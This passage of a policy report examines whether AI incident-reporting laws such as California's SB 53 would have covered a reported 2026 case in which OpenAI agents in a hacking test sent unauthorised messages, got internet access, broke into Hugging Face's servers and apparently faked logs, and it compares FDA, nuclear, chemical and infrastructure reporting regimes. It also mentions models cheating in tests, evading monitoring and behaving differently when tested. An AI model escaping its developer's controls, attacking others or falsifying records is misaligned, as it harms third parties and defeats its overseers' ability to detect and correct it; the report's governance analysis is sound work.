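The exception for tests is also open to dispute. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. Their reading fits the wording better, because the law excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the company had not planned for an attack on a real company. They could also cite the August account, in which the first unauthorised messages and internet access happened during training, before the test that led to the break-in.

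It is hardest to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in, which injured nobody and did limited financial harm, fell far short of the mass casualties or damage that these laws address. They add that most improvements in a model's capabilities make the possible consequences more severe, so greater hacking skill alone is weak evidence. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and the laws list unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a catastrophe could happen. A company's lawyers could still reasonably argue that the increase in risk was not material.

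The company also has to decide all this before it knows much. If the 15 days began with OpenAI's alert on 19 July, a report to California would have been due on 3 August, more than three weeks before the finding about faked logs came out. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are meant to produce this kind of information, so the duty to report should not depend on a company already having it.

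Europe's rules on serious incidents are broader than the American state laws, so OpenAI may have had a clearer duty to report there. Axios drew the same contrast.

### How California and OpenAI responded

At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, said the incident did not meet the threshold for a report and that the state had learned of it through voluntary public disclosure. His office had since briefed AI developers on their duties under SB 53 and was writing procedures for handling such events (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

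Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could find out about a serious cyberattack. She described the threshold for a loss of control as 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, but one injury is enough. Her objection still holds for any attack that is very costly but injures nobody. When she asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to give the incident a legal classification until the company had finished its investigation.

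A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make companies report every cyber incident they are involved in. That is sensible as a general rule, but it is a weak answer in this case because a company's own models escaped its control and attacked someone else, which is different from the common case of criminals breaking into a technology company.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Later that month, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived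 parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

OpenAI had opposed both bills, but on 21 August it asked for a stricter version of SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted the law to make companies monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or obtaining confidential information.

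### What a report would have left out

Even if the law had applied, OpenAI could have complied by submitting a report with just a date and a paragraph. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would probably not have answered, including some from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. The table shows several of these questions beside what OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed by 26 August.

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
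|---|---|
| How did the company detect the breach, and how long did it take? | A security alert on 19 July, eight days after agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. |
| Had anything similar happened before? | Yes. An internal team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. |
| Did the task push the models towards this behaviour? | Partly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. |
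| How did the safeguards differ from those on public models? | Several were missing. In later tests, the instructions and software used for ChatGPT could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. |
| When will the work restart, and under what controls? | Some research was resuming with compulsory monitoring. The largest planned training run of its kind was still on hold. |

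How worrying the behaviour is depends heavily on what caused it. If the missing safeguards explain most of it, the same model might be fairly safe in ordinary use. If training taught the model to cheat, the problem could reappear elsewhere. OpenAI did find that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the model. An official given only a date and a paragraph could not tell which explanation mattered more.

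Some questions are still open. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the last six days before the alert, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own networks. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs and did not get them. In a follow-up letter published by his office, he called the company's response "insufficient".

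### Whether an internal-use summary could have warned the state

A quarterly summary covering April to June could have alerted Cal OES to the unauthorised messages and internet access before the break-in or soon after it, but probably would not have. The staff who noticed the problem in May had not made its significance clear to the leaders handling the July outage, and whoever wrote the summary might have known even less. California also requires companies to summarise only the assessments they have made. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum standards for those assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or make them less rigorous.

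It is also unclear whether a model in training or testing is in "internal use", because the usual definition requires real work, and solving test problems hardly qualifies. Arnold and Llerena nevertheless describe OpenAI as having deployed the systems, and the harm to Hugging Face was the same whatever the definition. If officials accept the narrow definition, the summaries will exclude a period when models may have the fewest safeguards.

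A more detailed report might have revealed the gap in monitoring. OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of models in many of its major training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. If it had listed which activities it monitored, a careful reader could have asked why a hacking test with the filters off was not among them. Under the template by Delaney and colleagues, a company would report what fraction of known bad behaviour its monitors catch, but it could report a high figure for the activities it monitors and leave out the rest. Anthropic had a similar failure with its bioweapon filters, which existed but did not run on all the traffic.

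### Narrow and wide triggers

The best argument for a narrow definition is that officials can read only so many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and OpenAI says most such cheating consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. If companies had to report every attempt, officials could easily miss the serious ones. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, but they also list sorting that information among the state's unsolved problems.

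Cost is another argument. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals would require more staff, technology and review committees. He thought they could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals if the state eventually applied them more widely. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often cannot absorb such costs. This is a better argument against compulsory monitoring than against compulsory reporting, since a short report costs little to write. But the two duties are hard to separate, because a company can report only what it notices. A wide duty to report with no duty to monitor would favour companies that do not look for problems.

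Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the events most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. These include unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Companies would have to report theft of a model or loss of control even if it harmed nobody. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena would keep most reports brief and reserve the more onerous disclosures for the narrow categories in today's laws. If a full report would interfere with fixing the problem, the company could send a simple notice first and the details later. Companies could also combine and anonymise some reports so that they would not suffer for finding problems.

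Their proposal would have covered the Hugging Face case, but "unexpected" is a vague test, and a company could say afterwards that it had expected almost anything. A rule based on something observable, such as a model entering a computer system without the system owner's permission, would be easier to apply. OpenAI's proposal comes close to this. Such a rule would not necessarily produce many reports, since Anthropic found only three cases in its 141,000 logs. But it would have to cover less powerful models too, because one of the models in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model.

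Under a rule limited to other people's systems, a report would still have come too late for Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July. The law would have to cover models that get past their developer's own controls to give an earlier warning. OpenAI's staff saw this happen in late May, so with a 15-day deadline the report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the break-in. It would have described some odd messages and a brief lapse in internet restrictions, and an official would have needed considerable expertise to see why they mattered.

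## How do confidential reports on infrastructure, drugs and nuclear material work?

A drug company must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its test data before it gives a new medicine to any volunteer. A nuclear fuel plant must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of discovering that enriched uranium is missing. American reporting on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, is much less consistent. Much of it is voluntary, the compulsory programme for chemical plants lapsed in 2023, and a rule that would make companies report cyberattacks was still awaiting White House approval in November 2026. Drug trials are the closest match for internal AI use, because the FDA gets its information well before the product goes on sale.

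| | Who reports | Trigger and deadline | Secrecy | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security (PCII) | Anyone with non-public security information | None; voluntary | Exempt from public-records laws; limits on use in lawsuits and regulation | Whatever the sender chooses, including full assessments |
| Chemical plants (CFATS, lapsed 2023) | Plants with listed chemicals above set amounts | 60 days after reaching the amount | Special category for chemical security information | Chemical holdings, then security plans from high-risk plants |
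| Cyber incidents (CIRCIA, not yet in force) | Mostly larger organisations in 16 sectors, as proposed | 72 hours for a substantial incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Exempt from public-records laws; no use as evidence | Detailed account of the incident, with updates |
| Drug trials (FDA) | The trial's sponsor, usually a company | 30 days before the trial starts; 15 or 7 days for serious unexpected reactions | FDA does not reveal that an application exists unless it is already public | Trial plans and tabulated test data |
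| Nuclear material (NRC) | Licence holders with a gram or more of plutonium or certain uranium | Regular stock reports; one hour for loss, theft or attempted theft | Confidential commercial information, with stricter classes for security details | Itemised quantities |
| Nuclear material (IAEA) | Governments | 30 days after the month of a change; without delay for unusual losses | Limited to staff who need it for their duties | Itemised quantities |

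### Voluntary reports on infrastructure

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme. A 2002 law lets companies use it to tell the government confidentially about their weaknesses.

Suppose a power company hires testers, who find that an intruder could shut down a substation over the internet. The company wants to tell CISA, but attackers could use the testers' report if it leaked. Under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2024), the company sends the report with two short statements, one asking for protection and the other certifying that the information is not normally public.

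Protection begins when the programme office receives the report, before anyone has judged whether it qualifies. Within 30 days, the office acknowledges the report and gives it a tracking number. The programme's manager then decides "as soon as practicable" whether it qualifies, with no fixed deadline. If the manager is inclined to refuse, the company has 30 days to explain itself, and it can withdraw the report at any point before the final decision. The company can also choose whether the office returns a rejected report, destroys it or keeps it without protection. If the manager accepts the report, the office marks it as protected and files it in a database that records its handling from arrival to destruction.

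Nobody can then obtain the report through federal, state or local public-records laws. Without the company's consent, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit, and officials cannot use it for "collateral regulatory purposes", such as building a case that the company broke an unrelated rule. To read it, officials need training, homeland security duties and a need to know that particular information, according to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*.

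The company decides whether to send a summary or the full report. The definition of protected information covers security tests, risk evaluations, audits and past repairs, so the power company could send everything its testers wrote. It could also send a two-page summary, or leave out its worst substation. The manager decides whether the information is eligible for protection, not whether it is complete or correct.

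An AI company could not use PCII to meet a legal duty to report, because CISA excludes information that companies submit in place of complying with a regulatory requirement. It could perhaps voluntarily send CISA a copy of a report that California requires, because a submission counts as voluntary if the Department of Homeland Security has not used its legal powers to compel it. The information must also concern the security of critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on the country. This condition is harder to meet. A report on the defences of a large data centre might qualify, but one on an experimental model's tendency to cheat in tests probably would not.

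The programme's manager can also decide that all information of a certain type is protected as soon as it arrives, without individual review. If reports on the security of model weights count as infrastructure information at all, CISA could protect them this way without a new law.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) were compulsory for plants with chemicals that terrorists might steal or release, such as chlorine. The government listed more than 300 of these chemicals and set a threshold amount for each.

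A plant that reached a threshold had 60 days to complete an online questionnaire, called a Top-Screen, about which chemicals it had and how much of each. Officials used the answers to decide whether the plant was high-risk and, if so, which of four tiers it belonged in. Only high-risk plants then had to send an assessment of their vulnerabilities and a plan for dealing with them. These documents were classed as Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, a secrecy category of their own, and only trained people with a need to know could see them. CISA's *CFATS Resubmitting a Top-Screen Fact Sheet* explains that a plant might have to file again if it changed its operations, site or chemical holdings, because the change could move it to another tier.

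The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023 because Congress did not renew it. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but a senator's objection stopped the Senate from taking up the bill just before its summer recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Since then, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency has been unable to inspect plants, to make them report their chemicals or to enforce the security plans they had already agreed.

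The danger remained after the reports stopped. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates in *Chemical Security* that 89 million people lived or worked near a facility with high-risk chemicals in 2025. In September 2026 it recommended that the department offer options for the voluntary vetting of plant staff for terrorist ties, which suggests that the compulsory system had not returned.

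The Top-Screen would be worth copying for AI. Whether a plant had to file depended on a quantity it could measure, so it could not avoid filing by failing to assess its own risks, as an AI company in California might. An AI version could start with a short list of every model trained above a certain computing threshold, with each model's permissions and who can use it. Officials could then ask for full safety cases on the few that looked dangerous, so they would not have to read a long argument about every model.

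### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. More than four years later, no one has had to file a report under it, because the duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. That version is not public. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the White House review was still pending on 10 November. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, noted that such reviews have often taken only a few weeks. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

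The proposed reporting duty would cover an organisation in any of 16 infrastructure sectors if it is too big to count as a small business or meets one of 16 sets of other criteria (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Proposed Regulation on Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024)). A large hospital chain would be a typical case.

Suppose criminals lock the chain's patient records and demand money. The hospital must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident has occurred. Under the U.S. Code, CISA cannot set a shorter deadline. If the hospital pays, it must report the payment within 24 hours, and it can combine the two reports if it pays within the first 72 hours. Its law firm or security contractor may file for it, though the hospital remains responsible. It must then send prompt updates whenever it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA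 that the incident is over and fully resolved. It must also preserve the relevant data.

The statute lists what the report must contain, as far as the hospital knows it:

- which systems the attack affected, what they do and when the attack happened
- how the attack affected the hospital's operations
- which weaknesses the attackers exploited, what defences were in place and what methods the attackers used
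- what kinds of information they reached, and anything that might identify them

California's AI incident report, which includes a "short and plain statement", requires far less than a CIRCIA report. A CIRCIA report is still the victim's own description, but CISA would know where to look for the underlying evidence, and the hospital would have been legally required to keep it.

Since 9 November 2026, CISA's voluntary reporting form has had more detailed questions about the type of incident, and it uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Shared terms make it easier for CISA to see when several victims have the same attacker. AI companies have no equally established vocabulary for describing how a model misbehaved, so two reports on similar events might be hard to match.

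CIRCIA's secrecy rules are meant to remove reasons for staying silent. The U.S. Code exempts reports from federal and state public-records laws, and nobody can sue a hospital merely for submitting one. Courts and regulators cannot accept the report as evidence. A patient suing over stolen records could still get the hospital's security logs and ordinary emails, because the law protects only material created solely for reporting. CISA must omit the victim's identity when it warns other companies or the public.

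The slow start is partly because Congress left CISA to define which organisations and incidents the duty would cover. Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and less overlap with other rules. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, Khan (2026) warns that the phrase "critical safety incident" could cause similar trouble. California avoided the delay by putting its definition in the act, but that definition turned out not to cover the Hugging Face break-in. New York's office will be able to add to its rules after it starts receiving reports, which seems a better compromise than waiting years for a complete rule.

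CIRCIA may eventually cover AI companies too. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and the leading developers are not small businesses. A theft of model weights would probably meet CIRCIA's minimum definition because it would involve a "substantial loss of confidentiality". Unlike the state AI laws, that definition does not require anyone to be hurt.

The duty to report falls on the organisation that "experiences" the attack. If the rule had been in force in July 2026 and had covered both companies, Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in. OpenAI would have had to report only what its agents did to its own networks, and only if that was serious enough.

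### Drug trials

Before a new drug is tested on people, the trial's sponsor must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The sponsor is usually a drug company but can be a university or a single doctor. Ordinary laboratory and animal research does not require an application.

Suppose a company wants to give a new heart drug to 20 volunteers. Under the FDA's regulations on investigational drugs, its application includes the trial plan, details of how the drug is made, results from laboratory and animal tests, and anything the company knows about earlier use in people. For each toxicology study meant mainly to support the trial's safety, the company must include the full data in tables suitable for detailed review. The FDA's scientists can therefore check the company's conclusions against its data, which state officials cannot do with a summary of an AI risk assessment.

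The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. The company doesn't need a letter of approval from the FDA, so the FDA would not block the trial by failing to finish its review in time. But an independent ethics committee must approve the trial before it begins.

The company cannot then change the trial substantially without filing an amendment. The regulations give examples of changes that affect safety or, in later trials, the quality of the results. The examples include a higher dose, longer exposure, a significant increase in the number of volunteers, and dropping a test meant to monitor safety. The company must normally submit the amendment and get the ethics committee's approval before making the change. If volunteers are in immediate danger, it can act first and tell the FDA afterwards.

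These examples would translate quite well into a list of reportable changes for AI. Giving a model permission to start training runs is a little like raising the dose, letting another thousand employees use it is like enrolling more volunteers, and turning off its filters is like dropping a safety test.

During the trial, the company must promptly review safety information from every source, including foreign studies. It must report any suspected reaction that is serious and unexpected if there is evidence that the drug may have caused it. The report is due within 15 calendar days after the company decides that the information qualifies. If the unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the report is due within seven days after the company first receives the information, so internal debate cannot delay it. The company must also tell the other doctors running trials of the drug.

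Under these rules, a reaction is "unexpected" if it is not listed in the investigator's brochure (the company's guide to the drug for the doctors running its trials) or is more severe or specific than the brochure describes. A company can't get around this by listing every side effect it can imagine. A reaction that the brochure mentions only because similar drugs have caused it still counts as unexpected the first time this drug seems to cause it.

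A brochure would make Arnold and Llerena's proposed duty to report unexpected events much less vague. An AI company could file a list of the misbehaviour it had already seen in a model, and report anything that went beyond it. OpenAI would have had to report a model leaving messages for other agents without permission the first time its staff noticed it.

The company also has 15 days to report animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people, such as cancer, even if no volunteer has been harmed. It must report, too, if a known serious reaction becomes more common than the brochure suggests by a clinically important margin. The AI equivalents would be a bad test result or a rising rate of attempts to get around monitoring, neither of which would normally count as an incident under the state laws.

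The company gives the FDA detailed data at the start, individual reports on alarming events, and a summary progress report each year. Khan would like something similar for the transparency reports that AI companies publish. The law would specify which fields a report must contain and in how much detail, and companies would file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator so that someone could check that it was complete.

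At first, the FDA will not disclose even that a drug application exists unless someone has already disclosed or acknowledged it publicly, and the law protects trade secrets in the file. More becomes public as the drug approaches the market. Sponsors must register most trials after the earliest phase on a public website, and when the FDA approves the drug, it releases a summary of the safety and effectiveness data. A model that a company never intends to sell would not reach these stages. Lawmakers who copied the FDA's approach would have to choose another event to trigger disclosure, such as the end of the model's internal use, or accept that reports on these models might stay secret permanently.

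### Nuclear material

In the United States, anyone who wants to keep enriched uranium or plutonium for civilian use needs a licence, usually from the NRC. Under the rules in force before the NRC began rewriting its regulations in 2025, a licence holder with one gram or more of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 had to report its stock to a national database, normally at least once a year. Uranium-235 is the part of natural uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

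A plant that makes reactor fuel records all the nuclear material that arrives, leaves or changes form. When it ships a batch, it reports the transfer by the end of the next working day, and the plant that receives the batch files its own report within ten days. If the first plant reports sending 50 kilograms and the second reports receiving 48, officials can see the discrepancy without visiting either plant.

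The plant also stops periodically to measure everything it has, and compares the result with its books:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 40 and ships 55, it should have 85. If it measures 84.6, then 0.4 kilograms is unaccounted for. This doesn't prove theft, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. The plant has to work out whether those causes explain the gap.

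Licence holders have weeks to file the regular reports, but they must telephone the NRC's operations centre within one hour of discovering a loss, a theft or an attempted theft. None of the three state laws would require an AI company to report a failed attempt to copy its model weights.

The NRC receives itemised quantities, which it can check against other records. It treats reports on how a plant controls and accounts for its material as confidential commercial information, exempt from public release. Details of guards, alarms and other defences can fall into a stricter category, Safeguards Information, which is limited to vetted people with a need to know. The government classifies some information about the most dangerous material. Delaney and colleagues' separate annex on insiders follows a similar principle, with tighter rules for the pages that would help a thief.

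Governments in turn report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body in Vienna that checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty must accept the agency's safeguards. The United States, which has nuclear weapons, voluntarily accepts safeguards at some civilian sites. The IAEA's standard agreement, published in 1972, requires each government to run its own accounting system and send an initial inventory. The government must then report changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened, and send the material balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. If an unusual incident suggests that more material than an agreed limit may be missing, the government must report it without delay.

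Under the same agreement, a country that considers a plant's design information too sensitive to hand over can ask IAEA staff to examine it on the country's own premises, as long as the information remains available there for further checks. A regulator could likewise read an AI company's most detailed security documents on the company's premises, so that no copy would enter state files. Illinois already lets companies impose this condition on their private auditors. But without its own copies, a regulator would find it harder to compare companies or to go back to a report after something went wrong.

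### How closely these regimes resemble internal AI use

Kwon and Casper cite drugs and nuclear plants as industries where regulators get detailed information while the risks are still poorly understood. They argue that most duties for AI begin only at release. The drug rules are the better guide to timing. Under a 30-day rule like the FDA's, Anthropic would have had to file by 25 January 2026, a month before its staff started using Claude Mythos Preview and ten weeks before it announced the model.

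Still, a drug trial is much more contained than internal AI use. It has a set dose, a planned end and a fixed number of volunteers who have agreed to take the risk. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The drug also stays the same molecule, whereas developers keep altering their internal models. Kwon and Casper describe such a model as part of a changing network whose boundaries are hard to draw, and conventional rules are written for products with stable boundaries. If a company had to file before every significant change, as drug companies do, it might spend much of its time waiting, or the regulator might stop reading the filings.

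An AI regulator would also learn less than the FDA does from a full table of test results. Doctors can give a drug to hundreds of people, give others a placebo and count the reactions, but the AI laws are about rare catastrophes, which nobody can study by letting them happen. And an AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently because it is being tested.

The FDA's rules for drug trials offer more help in designing a report than the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. They set out what to file before a trial, which changes to report during it, and which surprises must be reported without delay. Stix and colleagues reviewed several industries, including drugs and nuclear reactor research, but gave most attention to the other three because they judged them most similar to AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly harm could spread. Their argument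 about the size of the danger is a good one, since an escaped germ can hurt anyone, while a bad trial normally hurts the people in it.

The infrastructure rules suit the part of an internal-use report that covers insiders. An AI company's account of who can copy its model weights is much like a power company's account of who can enter its control room, and secrecy serves the same purpose for both. The rules fit AI misbehaviour less well because they were written for companies that are attacked, and OpenAI's agents were the attackers. In such cases, the rules would often make the victim responsible for reporting instead of the AI company.

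Nuclear accounting is the most exact of these systems because it tracks material that can be weighed, but measurement errors can still be large. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. This is one reason the IAEA also relies on seals, cameras and inspectors.

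For AI the problem is worse, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company's stock would still balance after the theft. A regulator could still ask for a count of authorised copies, the machines that hold them and the people with access, and could compare the developer's records with those of the cloud company that hosts its models, much as officials compare the two ends of a uranium shipment. It could also count the computing power used to train each model, which determines whether the state laws cover it. But computing power is a less reliable guide to danger than the weight of plutonium, because two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in what they can do and in how often they try to get around their controls.

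## Can the recipient understand what it is sent?

At least in California, the recipient probably cannot yet fully understand what it is sent. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up its reporting systems under SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Two people would have ample time to read every summary that arrived, but not to check all the evidence behind each one, and the state may struggle to hire anyone qualified to do so.

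Two of the older regimes had far more staff and still did badly. Doctors at the FDA understood the drug-safety reports they received, but most of the reports contained nothing useful. The chemical-security programme had 242 positions but too few people who could judge a security plan, and it had approved no plans five years after Congress created it.

### Drug reports that nobody needed

Between 2006 and 2014, the FDA office for cancer and blood drugs received an average of 17,686 expedited safety reports a year, or about 70 every working day. Companies must file these reports within 7 or 15 days. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Khozin and colleagues, 2016) examined a random sample of 160 that the office received in 2015 and found that only 22, or 14%, were informative.

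*Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) explains why the rest were uninformative. More than half described reactions that the company had already listed as expected. Only 38 of the 160 described reactions that were serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug. Of those 38, 16 described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients with or without the drug, which left 22.

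A sample of 160 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the true share was probably between 9% and 19%. Cancer trials may also produce more useless reports than other trials, because people with advanced cancer often fall seriously ill whatever they are taking. But even at 19%, about four reports in five would have wasted a doctor's time.

The FDA had already tried to fix the problem. In September 2010 it issued a rule telling companies to look at reactions in aggregate, so that they would send fewer single cases in which nobody could tell whether the drug was responsible. But the number of reports per drug rose slightly afterwards. Jarow and colleagues blamed differences between countries' rules, unclear thresholds for aggregate reporting and companies' fear of legal liability. A company loses little by sending a useless report, but it could face a lawsuit if it holds back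 one that matters.

The office's medical officers spent a median of 10% and an average of 16% of their working time on these reports, and some spent as much as 55%, according to a survey in April 2016 (Khozin, *AI in Drug Development*). Meredith Chuk, one of the medical officers, told a conference in 2017 that the biggest problem was spotting real warning signs among so many reports (Oncology Practice Management, *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*).

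In 2016 the FDA's drug reviewers were receiving about 50,000 of these reports a year. Part of the trouble was that most came as PDF files or on paper, so reviewers could not easily search them or count similar cases. A pilot project showed that companies could file the same information as structured data, which software can sort and chart. In April 2024, eight years after the pilot began, the FDA issued guidance making this format compulsory.

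AI regulators will receive very few reports at first, but a broad duty to report unexpected behaviour could quickly change that, because models often try to cheat in tests. Drug companies sent in thousands of reports about reactions already listed in their brochures, so a similar list of known behaviours for each AI model would help only if the regulator also returned reports of behaviours already on it. The FDA took a long time to change its reporting format, so a state would do well to choose one before the first reports arrive.

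### Chemical plans that nobody could review

The director of the chemical-security programme wrote an internal memo about its problems in November 2011, four months after she took over. Caldwell (2012), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, described the memo to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The programme had not approved any plant's security plan or carried out any compliance inspections. The director blamed poor planning, weak internal controls and a workforce without the skills for the job. She also thought the programme relied too heavily on contractors. The Department of Homeland Security spent about $442 million on the programme between 2007 and 2012.

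The department disputed some of this. The under secretary in charge pointed out that the memo was not a formal audit and lacked context, and another official thought its tone was too negative. But programme officials told GAO that plans had stalled partly because the programme had no dedicated staff with the skills to review them and work with the plants. The plants' plans also varied in quality.

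The review process made things worse. The rules set 18 security standards and let each plant decide how to meet them, so reviewers had to judge whether a plant's fences, guards and computer defences were good enough together. Nobody had written guidance on how to do that, and reviewers treated the standards as a checklist. The programme then tried passing each plan from one specialist to the next, but thousands of plans ended up waiting for the one person who did the final quality check. In July 2012 it began using teams that read different parts of a plan at the same time. Contractors did the technical reading, and government staff made the decisions.

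By early 2013 the programme expected to approve 30 to 40 plans a month and had about 3,120 still to review. GAO's follow-up report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), estimated that the remaining reviews would take seven to nine years. The estimate left out about 900 plants that the programme had not yet assigned to a final risk tier.

The backlog shrank much faster than that. By April 2015 about 900 plans remained, and GAO expected the programme to finish them in 9 to 12 months, which implies 75 to 100 a month. But The Washington Times (2015) reported that GAO had found errors in what the plants told the government. One plant held more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas, and reported that a release would be dangerous up to 0.9 miles away. Investigators put the distance at 2.4 miles or more, which would put about seven times the area in danger. Officials had not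 taken steps to deal with such errors.

The programme also had problems sorting plants into risk tiers. Officials found a data error in the computer model that may have affected about 500 plants, some of which turned out not to be high-risk. In 2013 GAO criticised the model for considering mainly deaths and injuries, and leaving out economic damage and each plant's vulnerability. An AI regulator that used a short questionnaire to decide which models to review fully would depend heavily on whoever designed the questionnaire. If the questions covered only computing power, a specialist might never see a smaller model with unusually wide permissions.

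The skills a regulator needs can also change as the industry does, and AI changes much faster than chemical plants do. A later GAO report found that the programme's workforce planning for inspectors still did not include cybersecurity knowledge, although the plants they inspected might face cyberattacks.

Yet the programme did some good before it had approved anything. Officials told Caldwell that plants' assessments of their own vulnerabilities had led more than 1,600 of them to get rid of the listed chemicals, which also freed those plants from the rules. An AI company might likewise discover a missing filter while preparing a report, even if the official who received it would not have noticed. This is the best argument for requiring reports before a regulator is fully staffed. It holds only if companies have to look for such problems to complete the report, and asking for a summary of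 whatever assessments they have already made may not require that.

### How the nuclear regulator pays for expertise

The NRC gets most of its money from the companies it regulates, through an annual fee and hourly charges for reviewing applications and carrying out inspections. A company cannot withhold payment because it dislikes a decision. The fees pay for a permanent staff of engineers and physicists and for training the NRC's own inspectors. Before inspecting a plant alone, inspectors take courses at a centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, work under supervision and pass an oral examination.

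An AI regulator could copy the fees more easily than the training. A course on reactor design stays useful for years, while one on monitoring AI agents might need rewriting every few months. Teachers would also be hard to find, because most people who have watched a frontier model work inside a company were employed by that company. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that AI companies keep much of what they know about their models secret because they compete with one another, and that what becomes public circulates mainly among experts.

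### What staff and money the AI recipients have

Cal OES has 1,914 positions and a proposed budget of $3 billion for 2026–27, but most of the money is for grants and disaster funding. The budget request for SB 53 describes the two new positions as setting up ways for companies and the public to send reports. It does not mention reviewing the internal-use summaries or testing models.

Cal OES's part of SB 53 seems to have received little attention while the bill was in the legislature. The governor's administration said the official estimate left out the cost to Cal OES because of late amendments. If the legislature accepted both agencies' requests, the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would get eight positions and $2.2 million for the same act. That is four times as many new positions as Cal OES, which reads the reports, would get. In March 2026 the subcommittee's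 staff recommended leaving both requests undecided for now.

Cal OES oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and the state's system for assessing threats, so it probably has people who could judge whether a company protects its model weights well. The budget would add two positions at the cybersecurity centre to write a guide to cooperation on AI and cybersecurity. Cal OES has also hired at least one AI policy researcher, Michael Chen, who while at the University of Oxford helped write the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues on how to implement SB 53. It is less clear whether anyone at the agency could find a flaw in an argument that a model has no dangerous goals.

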